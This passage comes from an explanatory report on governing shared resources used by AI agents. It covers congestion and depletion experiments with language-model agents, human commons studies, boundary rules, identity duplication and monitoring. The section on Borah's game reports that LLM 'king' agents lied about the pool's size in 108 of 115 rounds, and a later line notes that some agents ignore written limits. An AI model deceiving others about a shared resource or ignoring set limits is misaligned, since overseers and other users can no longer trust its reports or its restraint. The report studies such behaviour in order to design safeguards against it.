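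Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the group's failure, but these agents won mostly by staying out. At a capacity of one, the agents in level 5 that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds, while the resource overloaded in 92%. An agent in this game also wins when it holds back in a round that the others overload. Only about 8% of rounds had no overload, so at least 76 of the 84 percentage points came from holding back. An agent that never requested a place would have won even more often while receiving nothing from the resource.

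### Larger models in the same game

Johnson bases the claim about stronger models on an earlier study by Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. Its agents are commercial models that read the rules, including the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the expected rate would be 31.25%.

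Mori and Johnson suggest that stronger models reason more alike and therefore act more alike. If N agents each request a place with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ].

If four agents each request a place half the time, the variance in the number of requests per round is 1 when they choose independently and 4 when they always make the same choice. In the second case, all four request places in half of the rounds, so the share of rounds with overload rises from 31% to 50%.

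Acting alike can't fully explain an overload rate of 72.5%, though. At least three agents request one of the two places in every overloaded round, so demand must have averaged at least 2.2 requests per round. The larger models also requested places too often.

The difference between larger and smaller models is weak evidence about capability. Besides model size, the study's 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness, which Mori and Johnson acknowledge may have affected the comparison. Personality alone had a much larger effect. When three larger models shared one place, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

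Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. Mori and Johnson sorted their agents into three behavioural types, and 19 of the 20 agents from large-model runs with four agents belonged to a type that took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But if a group of four overloads two places in 72.5% of rounds, its members must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average.

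### Identical agents acting alike

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Each day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the same road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

When the researchers told all the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, trips took 64 minutes. When they added one sentence warning that many drivers might follow this tip, about 96% of the agents used the same road, and trips took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Yet the groups remained stuck for all 100 rounds of the experiment. Each agent avoided the emptier road because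 it expected the others to go there.

Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced. Among the GPT agents, 98 out of 100 avoided the recommended road almost every time. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80.

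Reasoning had no consistent effect. With the warning, GPT-5.4-mini's trips took 92 minutes without reasoning, 70 with low reasoning effort and 75 with medium. But groups of the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but this added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's.

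Agents that act alike can also leave capacity unused. In the two-server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents with the same correct information all chose the larger server and completed six of a possible eight jobs. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

The table shows how many jobs groups completed when the researchers gave the whole group one unexplained number or gave each agent a different one.

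| Jobs completed (of 8) | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all groups, both arrangements used the same numbers equally often, and Sol sent almost the same share of requests to the larger server under both (160 and 158 out of 216). The gain therefore came from differences within each group rather than from a change in the model's overall preference. When all agents in a group shared a number, some groups moved to the smaller server together, which was even worse than all choosing the larger one.

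Neither giving Haiku agents different numbers nor telling them that nine of them remained led them to spread their requests across the servers. They did so only when a rule assigned agents with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server.

Whether crowding costs anything depends on supply and time. Suppose n jobs remain, the preferred server can process a jobs per round and the other b, and h rounds are left. If every agent keeps choosing the preferred server, the number of jobs the group loses is

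min(n, h · (a + b)) − min(n, h · a).

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the formula gives a loss of 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Haiku agents all chose the larger server in each of these conditions, and their losses matched the formula. A designer who tested them only with six jobs would not have detected the problem.

### Depletion when demand exceeds regrowth

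Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated an energy reserve shared by four agents. Each agent runs a household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a night and produces 7.25 by day, so together the four households need another 11 from the reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kilowatt-hours, and every run starts with it half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. In the main experiment, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrows, not the instructions or the households' needs. The table gives the average reserve gap, which is how far the reserve is below half full.

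| Fastest regrowth per round (kWh) | Demand ÷ fastest regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 1.1 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 1.2 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as regrowth could cover demand, so each would have had an almost perfect record if tested only at the first two levels. Once demand exceeded the fastest regrowth by 10%, every run had a larger gap than any run of the same model without scarcity.

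In the harshest condition, the households could have prevented this by saving only about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a night between them, or less than half a kilowatt-hour each. Patient, self-interested households would have kept the reserve healthy, but the agents drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

In the harshest condition, the average reserve fell below the level at which it grows fastest between rounds 5 and 7, but typically did not run out until between rounds 14 and 20. The households then had to buy electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of these purchases came in the second half of the 24 rounds. A 12-round run, the length used in GovSim, would have ended before nearly all of them.

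Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested whether the agents had trouble because the reserve recovered slowly. They made it regrow almost as fast as in the condition with abundant supply, but raised the households' needs so that demand was again 20% above the fastest regrowth. The gaps were even larger, at 63% for GPT and Gemini and 72% for Grok, so slow recovery was not the main problem.

High reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap in the harshest condition fell from 46% to 10%. Grok's stayed at 58%, and GPT's rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers can't tell whether the agents planned too little, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate.

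### Choosing supply levels and reading the failures

A designer should first estimate how much the agents would use if none of them held back, then choose supply levels above and below that amount. For a stock that regrows, the four ratios in the energy study (0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) are a good starting point. For congestion with few agents, the designer can test every capacity, as Johnson did. With many agents, the designer could test a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the capacity they would need, then add levels near the point where the results change.

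At each level, the designer should also calculate the best result a planner could achieve and, for congestion, the expected result of independent random choices. If even the planner can't preserve the stock, a collapse is not evidence about the agents. Only the supply should change between levels. For depletion, it helps to repeat one ratio with faster regrowth and higher demand. Those runs should continue until the stock settles or runs out.

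A test of overuse under abundance and scarcity has to measure use of the shared resource. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, halved the number of jobs from which five agents could earn energy, and found that small models stayed active while larger ones dropped out sooner. But an agent drops out when its own energy runs out, and a model with 9 billion parameters uses 1.5 times as much energy per token as one with 4 billion. The result reflects the energy needed to run a larger model, and doesn't show that larger models overuse shared resources.

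The table lists the most informative patterns. Each suggests a likely cause, which the designer should then check.

| Resource | Pattern across supply levels | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Overload when capacity is scarce, idle capacity when it is plentiful, and similar demand at every level | Agents don't adjust to capacity | State the capacity clearly |
| Congestion | Average demand is about right, but swings between too much and too little | Agents act alike | Give each agent a different number |
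| Congestion | One server is overloaded while another is idle | Agents act alike, or don't know that the other server works | Show them that it works, then give them different numbers |
| Depletion | The stock falls even when regrowth could cover demand | Agents misunderstand regrowth or take more than they need | Tell them the sustainable amount |
| Depletion | The stock falls only when demand exceeds regrowth | Agents don't cut back, through impatience, poor planning or distrust | Test one agent alone, then with partners that always hold back |
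| Depletion | The stock stays high while agents go without | Agents are too cautious | Tell them the sustainable amount |

Changing the supply during a run is also worthwhile, because agents that cope with a steady supply may not notice when it changes. In the two-server experiment, groups of GPT-6 Luna agents almost never tried the recovered server while the status report still listed it as down, and they missed 61% of their deadlines during that time. When Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that the server could recover, without revealing when, the agents missed 7%.

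## Setting boundaries: who may use the resource, where, when and how much

If agents deplete a resource as soon as demand exceeds regrowth, the designer has to limit use. A boundary rule does this by setting who may use the resource, where, when or how much. Each kind of limit changes an agent's reasons for holding back differently, as the lake with five fishers shows.

Limiting membership keeps newcomers from taking the fish that members leave in the water, but gives members little reason to leave any. If only three agents may fish, each still gains a tonne by overfishing and bears only 0.67 tonnes of the two-tonne loss it causes. Limiting membership is enough when members can't catch much. Six agents that can each catch at most 8 tonnes a month take no more than 48, but a seventh could raise the total to 56.

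Dividing the lake into five ponds, one per agent, makes each agent bear the whole loss of two tonnes, as long as the fish stay put. Suppose that after the fish regrow, a share m of them spreads evenly over all five ponds. An agent that takes an extra tonne then reduces the stock in its own pond by

2 · (1 − m) + 2m/5

tonnes. If more than 62.5% of the fish spread, the loss is below one tonne and overfishing pays again.

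Taking turns works well on a server because the full capacity is available at each agent's turn. On the lake, an agent that takes too much in its month leaves fewer fish for the next agent, so taking turns there also requires a catch limit.

An enforced quota of 10 tonnes stops an agent from taking more than that. It also removes the agent's reason to rush, because nobody else may take its share. But someone has to set the total correctly. If a lake's stock has shrunk to 90 tonnes, five fixed quotas of 10 tonnes eventually empty it, while five quotas of a tenth of the current stock keep it at 90.

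### Territories among people

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), groups of five students collected tokens on a shared computer screen. New tokens appeared only next to existing ones, much like the apples in the commons game. In the first round, anyone could harvest anywhere, and the groups took every token in 82 seconds on average. Each person collected about 180 tokens, but members of a careful group could have collected about 540 each.

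Before the second round, 20 of the groups could pay to divide the screen into five private plots, and nine did. Students could still take tokens from each other's plots, and the computer had only a 10% chance of catching and fining them for each token. Even so, students in groups with plots collected 278 tokens each and made the resource last 290 seconds, compared with 178 tokens and 86 seconds in groups that had turned the plots down. Groups did about as well when the researchers imposed the plots, so the benefit didn't depend on having chosen them.

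Most theft happened within a few squares of a border, and students stole more from neighbours whose plots held more tokens than their own. Managing a plot carefully therefore also made it more likely to be raided. When the researchers removed the plots for the third round, harvests in the groups that had chosen them fell to about 200 tokens per person. Students who had voted for the plots kept harvesting cautiously, and those who had voted against them collected more at their expense.

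People can also create territories without any official rule. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, kept a similar resource open to all throughout. Groups that could not communicate depleted it quickly, while groups that talked face to face agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had used private plots in an earlier experiment made effective rules sooner, but they mostly copied those plots. Newcomers needed one more round to make effective rules, and their rules were more varied.

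Lobster fishers in Maine have long had territories of this kind. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how these territories have changed, describes how groups of fishers from each harbour defended their boundaries by secretly destroying intruders' gear. This was illegal, and the state did not recognise the territories. In a later book with the same main title, Acheson calls the fishery one of the most successful in the world, with stable catches since the Second World War and record highs more recently. This success can't be attributed to the territories alone, because the fishers also limit their traps and mark breeding females. According to Maine Sea Grant's *The Lobster Gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, better gear, boats and navigation are bringing in more fishers, which can strain the old agreements. Greater harvesting skill can therefore weaken a boundary as well as deplete the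 stock directly.

Badly placed boundaries can make overuse worse. *TURF wars* reports an experiment in which members of divided fisheries caught 20% more fish than members of united ones but earned 37% less, and broke more rules. The study warns fishery managers about competition between groups. If fish can cross a boundary, groups on either side have the same reason to overfish as two individuals who share a lake.

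### One guard among twelve

Learning agents can also establish territories. Perolat and colleagues ran a version of the commons game in which only one of the twelve agents could remove others with the beam. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest carefully enough that its apples generally kept growing. The others generally depleted the rest of the map and collected less.

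Exclusion protected the apples because a guard that left an apple unpicked could itself harvest whatever grew around it. The guard could learn this without any concern for the group.

Dividing a resource can badly hurt the people who are excluded from part of it. Suppose one of the five fishers fences off half the lake and catches 25 tonnes a month there, while the other four each catch 12 tonnes in the other half in the first month. That leaves only 2 tonnes of fish in their half, too few to breed, so the four catch nothing after that. Over a year the group catches 348 tonnes, more than twice the 160 it would catch if all five overfished the undivided lake. But the owner gets 300 of those tonnes, and the others get 12 each, less than the 32 each they would have caught in the overfished, undivided lake.

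Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam and compared maps whose regions had single entrances, extra entrances or no walls. Inequality was greater where each region had a single entrance and was easy to guard. For a long time, the first agent to learn to keep others out got most of the apples. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer than the rest. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

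Late in training, an agent always did better with a strategy that used the beam, however many others used it. Yet the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it. Agents therefore have reason to guard more than is good for the group. A designer who wants the protection without the inequality can assign equal plots from the start instead of letting agents compete for them.

### Learning to take turns

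Agents can learn to take turns without anyone assigning the turns. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery. Each agent saw only its own previous effort and reward, not the stock or the other agents. The researchers then also showed all the agents a number that cycled through a fixed list, such as 1, 2, 3, 4. The number had no meaning and did not affect the fish or the rewards.

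In one run with four agents, two learned to fish when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, four agents in the same conditions all fished at every step, at about 40% of full effort. In another run, two agents shared a signal with three values. They took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover.

The signal increased the agents' total earnings by 258% on average. That average includes one increase of 3,306%, so the gain in a typical setting was probably much smaller. Danassis and colleagues also varied how abundant the fish were, up to the point where the stock would survive even if everyone fished at full effort. Below that point, the range of conditions in which the agents kept the fishery going was 46% wider on average with the signal. When fish were abundant, the signal raised earnings by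 less than 10% and slowed learning.

The designer doesn't need to know the number of agents for the signal to help. With 32 agents, a signal with 16 values raised earnings by 263% on average, and one with 48 values raised them by 474%, perhaps because a longer cycle leaves room for more rest periods. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. These results come from PPO, and when the researchers used DDPG instead, they found no sustainable strategy in any condition, with or without the signal.

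A common signal works here because each agent trains its own network and can learn its own response. Copies of one language model may all respond the same way, as some did in the two-server experiment, so assigning each copy a turn is safer. The fishery agents also trained together, and nothing punishes an agent that fishes out of turn, so a newcomer might not follow their arrangement.

### A quota that changes with the stock

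Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, trained an artificial agent to take into account the state of the resource and how members have behaved, both of which fixed quotas ignore. In their game, an allocator divides a pool of up to 200 units among four people. Each person's allocation acts as a quota because nobody can keep more than they receive. Each person keeps some units and returns the rest, which grow by 40%. If the allocator hands out all 200, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool, so each can keep about 14.

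Simple rules did badly. When everyone received an equal share, players could keep everything and rely on the others, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. The opposite rule gave each player a share proportional to what they had returned in the previous round, so anyone who returned nothing received nothing and could never return anything again. No group finished with all four players active, and some finished with only one.

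Koster and colleagues trained the allocator on neural networks that imitated human players, rewarding it for the total that these simulated players kept. With new human players, the allocator kept 65% of groups going to the end, more than half of those groups with all four players. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal.

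When the pool was low, the trained allocator favoured players who had returned a lot and cut off those who had not, usually for one to five rounds. It then brought them back with a generous offer. When the pool was nearly full, it shared more equally. The researchers condensed this into a formula that they could explain to players:

player's share = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (player's last return / all players' last returns), where w = (R/200)²².

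Here R is the size of the pool. A player who returned nothing in the previous round gets 50 units if the pool is full, about 15 if it holds 190, about 4 if it holds 180 and almost nothing if it holds 150. Returning units therefore matters most to a player's own income when the pool is most depleted. A player who has dropped out can come back once the pool recovers.

In a direct comparison, the formula produced about the same earnings as the trained allocator, with less inequality. A retrained allocator later produced somewhat higher earnings than the formula, but again with more inequality. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again. The instructions may partly account for these views, because they explained how the formula worked but gave only the trained allocator's goal. The players were people from the UK and the US, so artificial agents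 might respond differently to either method.

### When one agent may take everything that is left

Some boundaries give one member more rights than the others. In Borah's game, four copies of a model share a pool of up to $120, and whatever they leave doubles, up to that limit. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking $3 therefore earns the agent $1 and costs it $0.75, while the other three lose $2.25 in total.

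In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30. In the second version, a "boss" with the same limit moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" moves last and may take everything left in the pool. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie about it. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per model in each version.

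| Model | Equal rights | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. Borah also replaced the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D" for two of the models, and the results barely changed, so a stereotype of kings does not fully explain how those two models behaved.

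The guard in the apple game was careful because it could keep others away from the apples it spared. A king lacks that right. It can take the whole pool on its move, but if it leaves some to regrow, it can't stop the other three from taking up to $90 of the regrown pool before it moves again.

With o3 and o4-mini, the subordinates took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount even more often than the king did. Greater capability did not prevent overuse either. GPT-5 groups with a king lasted 3.8 rounds on average, while groups of the older GPT-4o always lasted the full 12. In separate tests, all six models in the table nearly always recognised that harvesting sustainably earns more over several rounds than taking everything at once.

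When the agent managing the resource (the "king") could lie about the stock, it gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models reported less than the true amount, which gave the other agents a reason to take less. An agent that manages a shared resource should therefore have a cap on its own use, and the others need a way to check the stock without relying on that agent's reports.

### One operator, many agents

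All these boundaries work only if the group can tell its members apart. That is usually easy in a fishing village, but a company can start ten copies of an agent in minutes and give each a different name. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

Suppose five operators fish the lake with one agent each, and every agent has a quota of 10 tonnes a month. One operator then registers nine more copies. The 14 agents may now catch 140 tonnes a month from a lake that holds 100, so they can empty it in the first month without breaking a rule. Even with only one extra copy, six agents catching their full quotas would empty the lake in three months.

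The designer could instead fix the total at 50 tonnes a month and divide it equally among all registered agents. This protects the fish, but the operator with ten agents catches 36 tonnes, while the other four operators, with one agent each, catch 3.6 tonnes apiece. They can recover their share only by registering copies of their own agents. If all five operators run ten agents, each gets 10 tonnes again, but together they pay for 50 agents instead of five.

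Giving each agent one plot or turn also fails if an operator can create more agents. Expulsion by vote achieves little if the expelled operator can return under a new name. Koster and colleagues' formula is only partly vulnerable to extra identities. When the pool is full, the formula divides it equally, so a player with ten identities would receive 77% of it in a game with three honest players. When the pool is low, the formula pays in proportion to contributions, so ten identities that split one player's contribution would together earn only one player's reward. Rules based on contributions are therefore harder to exploit with extra identities than equal shares are, although a purely proportional rule shuts out anyone who falls behind.

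The designer can also deal with identities directly.

| Remedy | Why copies stop paying | Cost | How an operator might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota per accountable operator | All of an operator's agents share one allowance | Someone has to trace each agent to its operator, and a fair quota may have to reflect how many people the operator serves | Shell companies |
| Deposit for each agent | The operator loses the deposit if inspectors find a copy | It ties up money and keeps out poorer operators | Paying, if the resource is worth more |
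| Verified identity | Each person or company can register only once | Staff time, delays, loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents | Buying or renting other people's identities |

A deposit must be large to deter operators from adding extra agents. When five operators share 50 tonnes a month equally, the first to add a second agent raises its catch from 10 to 16.7 tonnes. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the extra agent each month, the deposit must be worth at least 67 tonnes, or more than six months of an honest operator's catch. A non-refundable monthly fee would have to be 6.7 tonnes per agent, or two thirds of an honest operator's catch.

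A quota per operator is the best starting point for a resource that can run out, because operators gain nothing by copying their agents but can still run as many as they like. It works only if the system can refuse requests beyond the quota, since some agents ignore written limits, as some web crawlers ignore websites' access rules. It also needs some verification, or one operator can pose as several. To avoid checking everybody, the designer can reserve a small part of the resource for unverified agents, such as 5 of the lake's 50 tonnes. Unverified copies then compete only for those 5 tonnes, however many there are, and the five verified operators still get 9 tonnes each.

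## Monitoring use

Quotas help only if somebody can tell how much each operator takes. A monitor on the lake can look at the stock, the total catch or each agent's catch, but each measure leaves something out.

A monitor can sometimes work out the total catch from the stock. The fish left after the month's catch double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. If a full lake grows back only to 80 tonnes, 40 remained and the agents caught 60. But if it refills to 100, they could have caught anything from 0 to 50 tonnes. The total doesn't show who overfished, since 60 tonnes could mean that five agents caught 12 each, or that one caught 20 and the other four caught 10 each. Individual catches show this, but they can seem acceptable while the fish disappear, as when agents keep to fixed quotas on a lake that has shrunk.

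A monitor with all three can check them against each other. If the agents report catching 50 tonnes but the lake's stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80, the reports are 10 tonnes short. Either a member is lying or an outsider is fishing, but the monitor can't tell which from the totals.

A server has no stock to watch, so the monitor needs the number of requests in each round. If a server that can process 45 requests per round receives 90 in one round and none in the next, its average load equals its capacity, even though it was overloaded in the first round.

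### Informing users and catching offenders

Monitoring can inform users about the resource, so that they agree to take less or see that others are holding back. It can also provide evidence for a penalty, which requires knowing what each user did.

Informing users does not always require compulsory reports. *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) compared one mandatory and two voluntary ways of sharing information in a laboratory game, and found that one of the voluntary ways could lead people to take less on average than the mandatory one.

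Brazil's campaign against deforestation in the Amazon used monitoring mainly to support penalties. From 2004, a satellite system detected large clearings in near real time, and the government used satellite data to plan inspections. According to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement*, the number of notices that could lead to fines rose by 36% in the first phase of the campaign and the average fine tripled, while annual deforestation was 18% lower than in 2000–2003. The satellites may explain only part of these changes, because the campaign also brought more money, staff and training.

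### Six field trials

Communities that choose to monitor may differ from the rest in other ways, so Cox and colleagues' review can't isolate the effect of monitoring. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which communities in six countries would get a monitoring programme.

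| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

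Purohit describes the programme in a brief with the same title. Organisers trained local monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year, then shared the findings with residents. In five countries, at least 80% of the chosen communities monitored every quarter. Far fewer did so in Brazil, where some could not use the sensors. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* adds that uptake was less likely where leaders or residents struggled to coordinate.

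Across all six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised users' satisfaction and knowledge, each "by modest amounts". The effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

The Ugandan trial shows that a monitored area can improve while the resource as a whole does not. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports that six paid monitors per village measured forest use along fixed paths and presented the results at village meetings. The programme had no detectable effect on the main index of forest use, and the estimated effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

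Satellite images suggested a reason. In the monitored areas, 0.2% of the forest disappeared, compared with 0.4% in villages without the programme, so the programme saved about 450 square metres per village. But in less monitored forest nearby, including forest next to neighbouring villages, about 12,600 square metres more disappeared per village, 28 times as much as the programme had saved.

The estimate of the saving is fragile, and two villages with extreme losses nearby account for much of the increase elsewhere. Without them, the overall loss was still higher with monitoring, but by much less. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their cutting because they feared penalties. The villagers' views on breaking the rules had hardly changed, and people who attended meetings thought it more likely that neighbours would notice an offence. (People who attend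 meetings may differ from those who stay away, so this comparison is weaker than the random one.)

Newer research has not settled how well such programmes work. Marion, Storhaug and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Land Management Policies on the Environment and People*, reviewed 58 studies of protected areas, land rights and community management, including monitoring. They judged half of the quantitative evidence to have a high risk of bias.

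### Who watches, and who pays

Before the Ugandan trial, outsiders already patrolled the forest at least once a week in three out of four villages, but 46% of the villagers surveyed found it hard to judge the forest's size. The patrols may have deterred some cutting, but they did little to inform forest users.

Users who watch each other learn more, but someone has to do the watching. Suppose one of the lake's fishers must give up a tonne of catch to stop another from taking an extra tonne. This saves the four honest fishers 1.6 tonnes in total, so it is worthwhile for them as a group, but the one who does it saves only 0.4 tonnes and loses overall. Watching is therefore a social dilemma too, unless the four share the loss and give up 0.25 tonnes each.

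Some groups of people do this work anyway. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to find out how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, meaning people who contribute more when others do, and a survey to measure how much effort members put into monitoring. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation.

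Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. In a later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values. Having a say in the rules may also make users more willing to monitor use. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons* analysed 177 forest user groups and found that monitoring was most likely where users designed the rules themselves.

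Monitoring that outsiders pay for can stop when the funding ends. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* describes programmes where this happened, as well as reports that piled up unread until termites ate them.

A model by Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom, which Li and colleagues review, shows why the watcher's own costs matter. An upstream farmer can steal water, and a downstream farmer can watch. Let B be the value of the stolen water, P the fine, C the cost of watching and R the watcher's reward for catching a thief. Watching detects a theft with probability μ. If a thief who is caught keeps the water but pays the fine, neither farmer gains by changing behaviour when

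share of turns with watching = B / (μ · P)

share of turns with theft = C / (μ · R).

With B = 10, P = 40, C = 1, R = 10 and μ = 0.5, the downstream farmer watches half the time and the upstream farmer steals in 20% of turns. Doubling the fine (P) leaves theft at 20%, because the downstream farmer then watches half as often. Halving the cost of watching (C) or doubling the watcher's reward (R) cuts theft to 10%.

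### Agents that remember who did what

Around 2021, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind compared identifiable and anonymous players in Cleanup, a game in which players must clean a polluted river for apples to grow. Groups of people and groups of reinforcement-learning agents both did better when players could recognise each other. But the researchers had given the agents a motivation to keep a good reputation, so the result does not show that agents without one would act differently when identifiable.

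*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reputation system among 20 copies of GPT-4o-mini, some with a prosocial character and others with a selfish one. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and scored it from −1 to 1. It also judged its own reputation, decided whether to deal with the partner again and could gossip to other agents. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, and traded as investors and trustees who could break their agreements. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

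| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents could judge partners from their own experience. Ren and colleagues analysed the content of gossip in the energy-saving game and found that about 90% of it was positive. They contrast this with human gossip, but 85% of the agents' choices were cooperative, so there may have been little uncooperative behaviour to report.

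The large effect of reputation is harder to interpret because the agents with reputations also had instructions to consider how others saw them. Those instructions might promote cooperation even if agents learned nothing about each other.

None of these games has a stock that regrows. One of the main reasons to behave well is that others can refuse to trade with a cheat. A shared lake would remove that reason unless the group could exclude the cheat, because the others would still have to share the fish. A direct test would have the same agents fish a lake in four versions of the game. The first would show them only the stock, the second would add the total catch, the third would add each agent's catch without names, and the fourth would add the names. GovSim normally uses the fourth version. More information might not help every model, since o3-mini did better in Yadav and colleagues' game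 when it was shown less.

### When half the suspects are innocent

Suppose 100 agents share a resource and 5 of them overharvest. A monitor detects 90% of the offenders but also flags 5% of the innocent agents. On average, it flags 4.5 offenders and 4.75 innocent agents, so a heavy first penalty would punish an innocent agent slightly more than half the time.

The problem gets worse as offences become rarer. The table also shows what happens if the monitor checks every suspect a second time and keeps only those it flags again.

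| Offenders among 100 agents | Offenders flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Innocent share of suspects | Innocent share after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 18% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% | 23% |

When a rule works well, violations become rare, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. A second check helps only if its errors are independent of the first check's. For example, an agent whose legitimate work comes in bursts may look suspicious every time, and the monitor will then wrongly flag it on both checks.

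Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor with this error rate checks an innocent agent once a month, the agent has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With hourly checks, it has a 71% chance in a single day.

The same records are still good enough to inform the group. If the monitor flags 9.25 agents on average and the designer knows both error rates, the estimated number of offenders is

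(9.25 − 0.05 · 100) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.

The group can thus learn how common overuse is without knowing who is responsible. Errors that would be unfair to an individual matter much less in a group total.

### What changes when the users are software

Artificial agents can be very easy to monitor, because the service they use can record every request. In the irrigation model, theft falls when monitoring is easier, so agents that respond to incentives should be easier to restrain than farmers in this respect. Recording requests also doesn't depend on volunteers, unlike forest patrols that people carry out in their free time.

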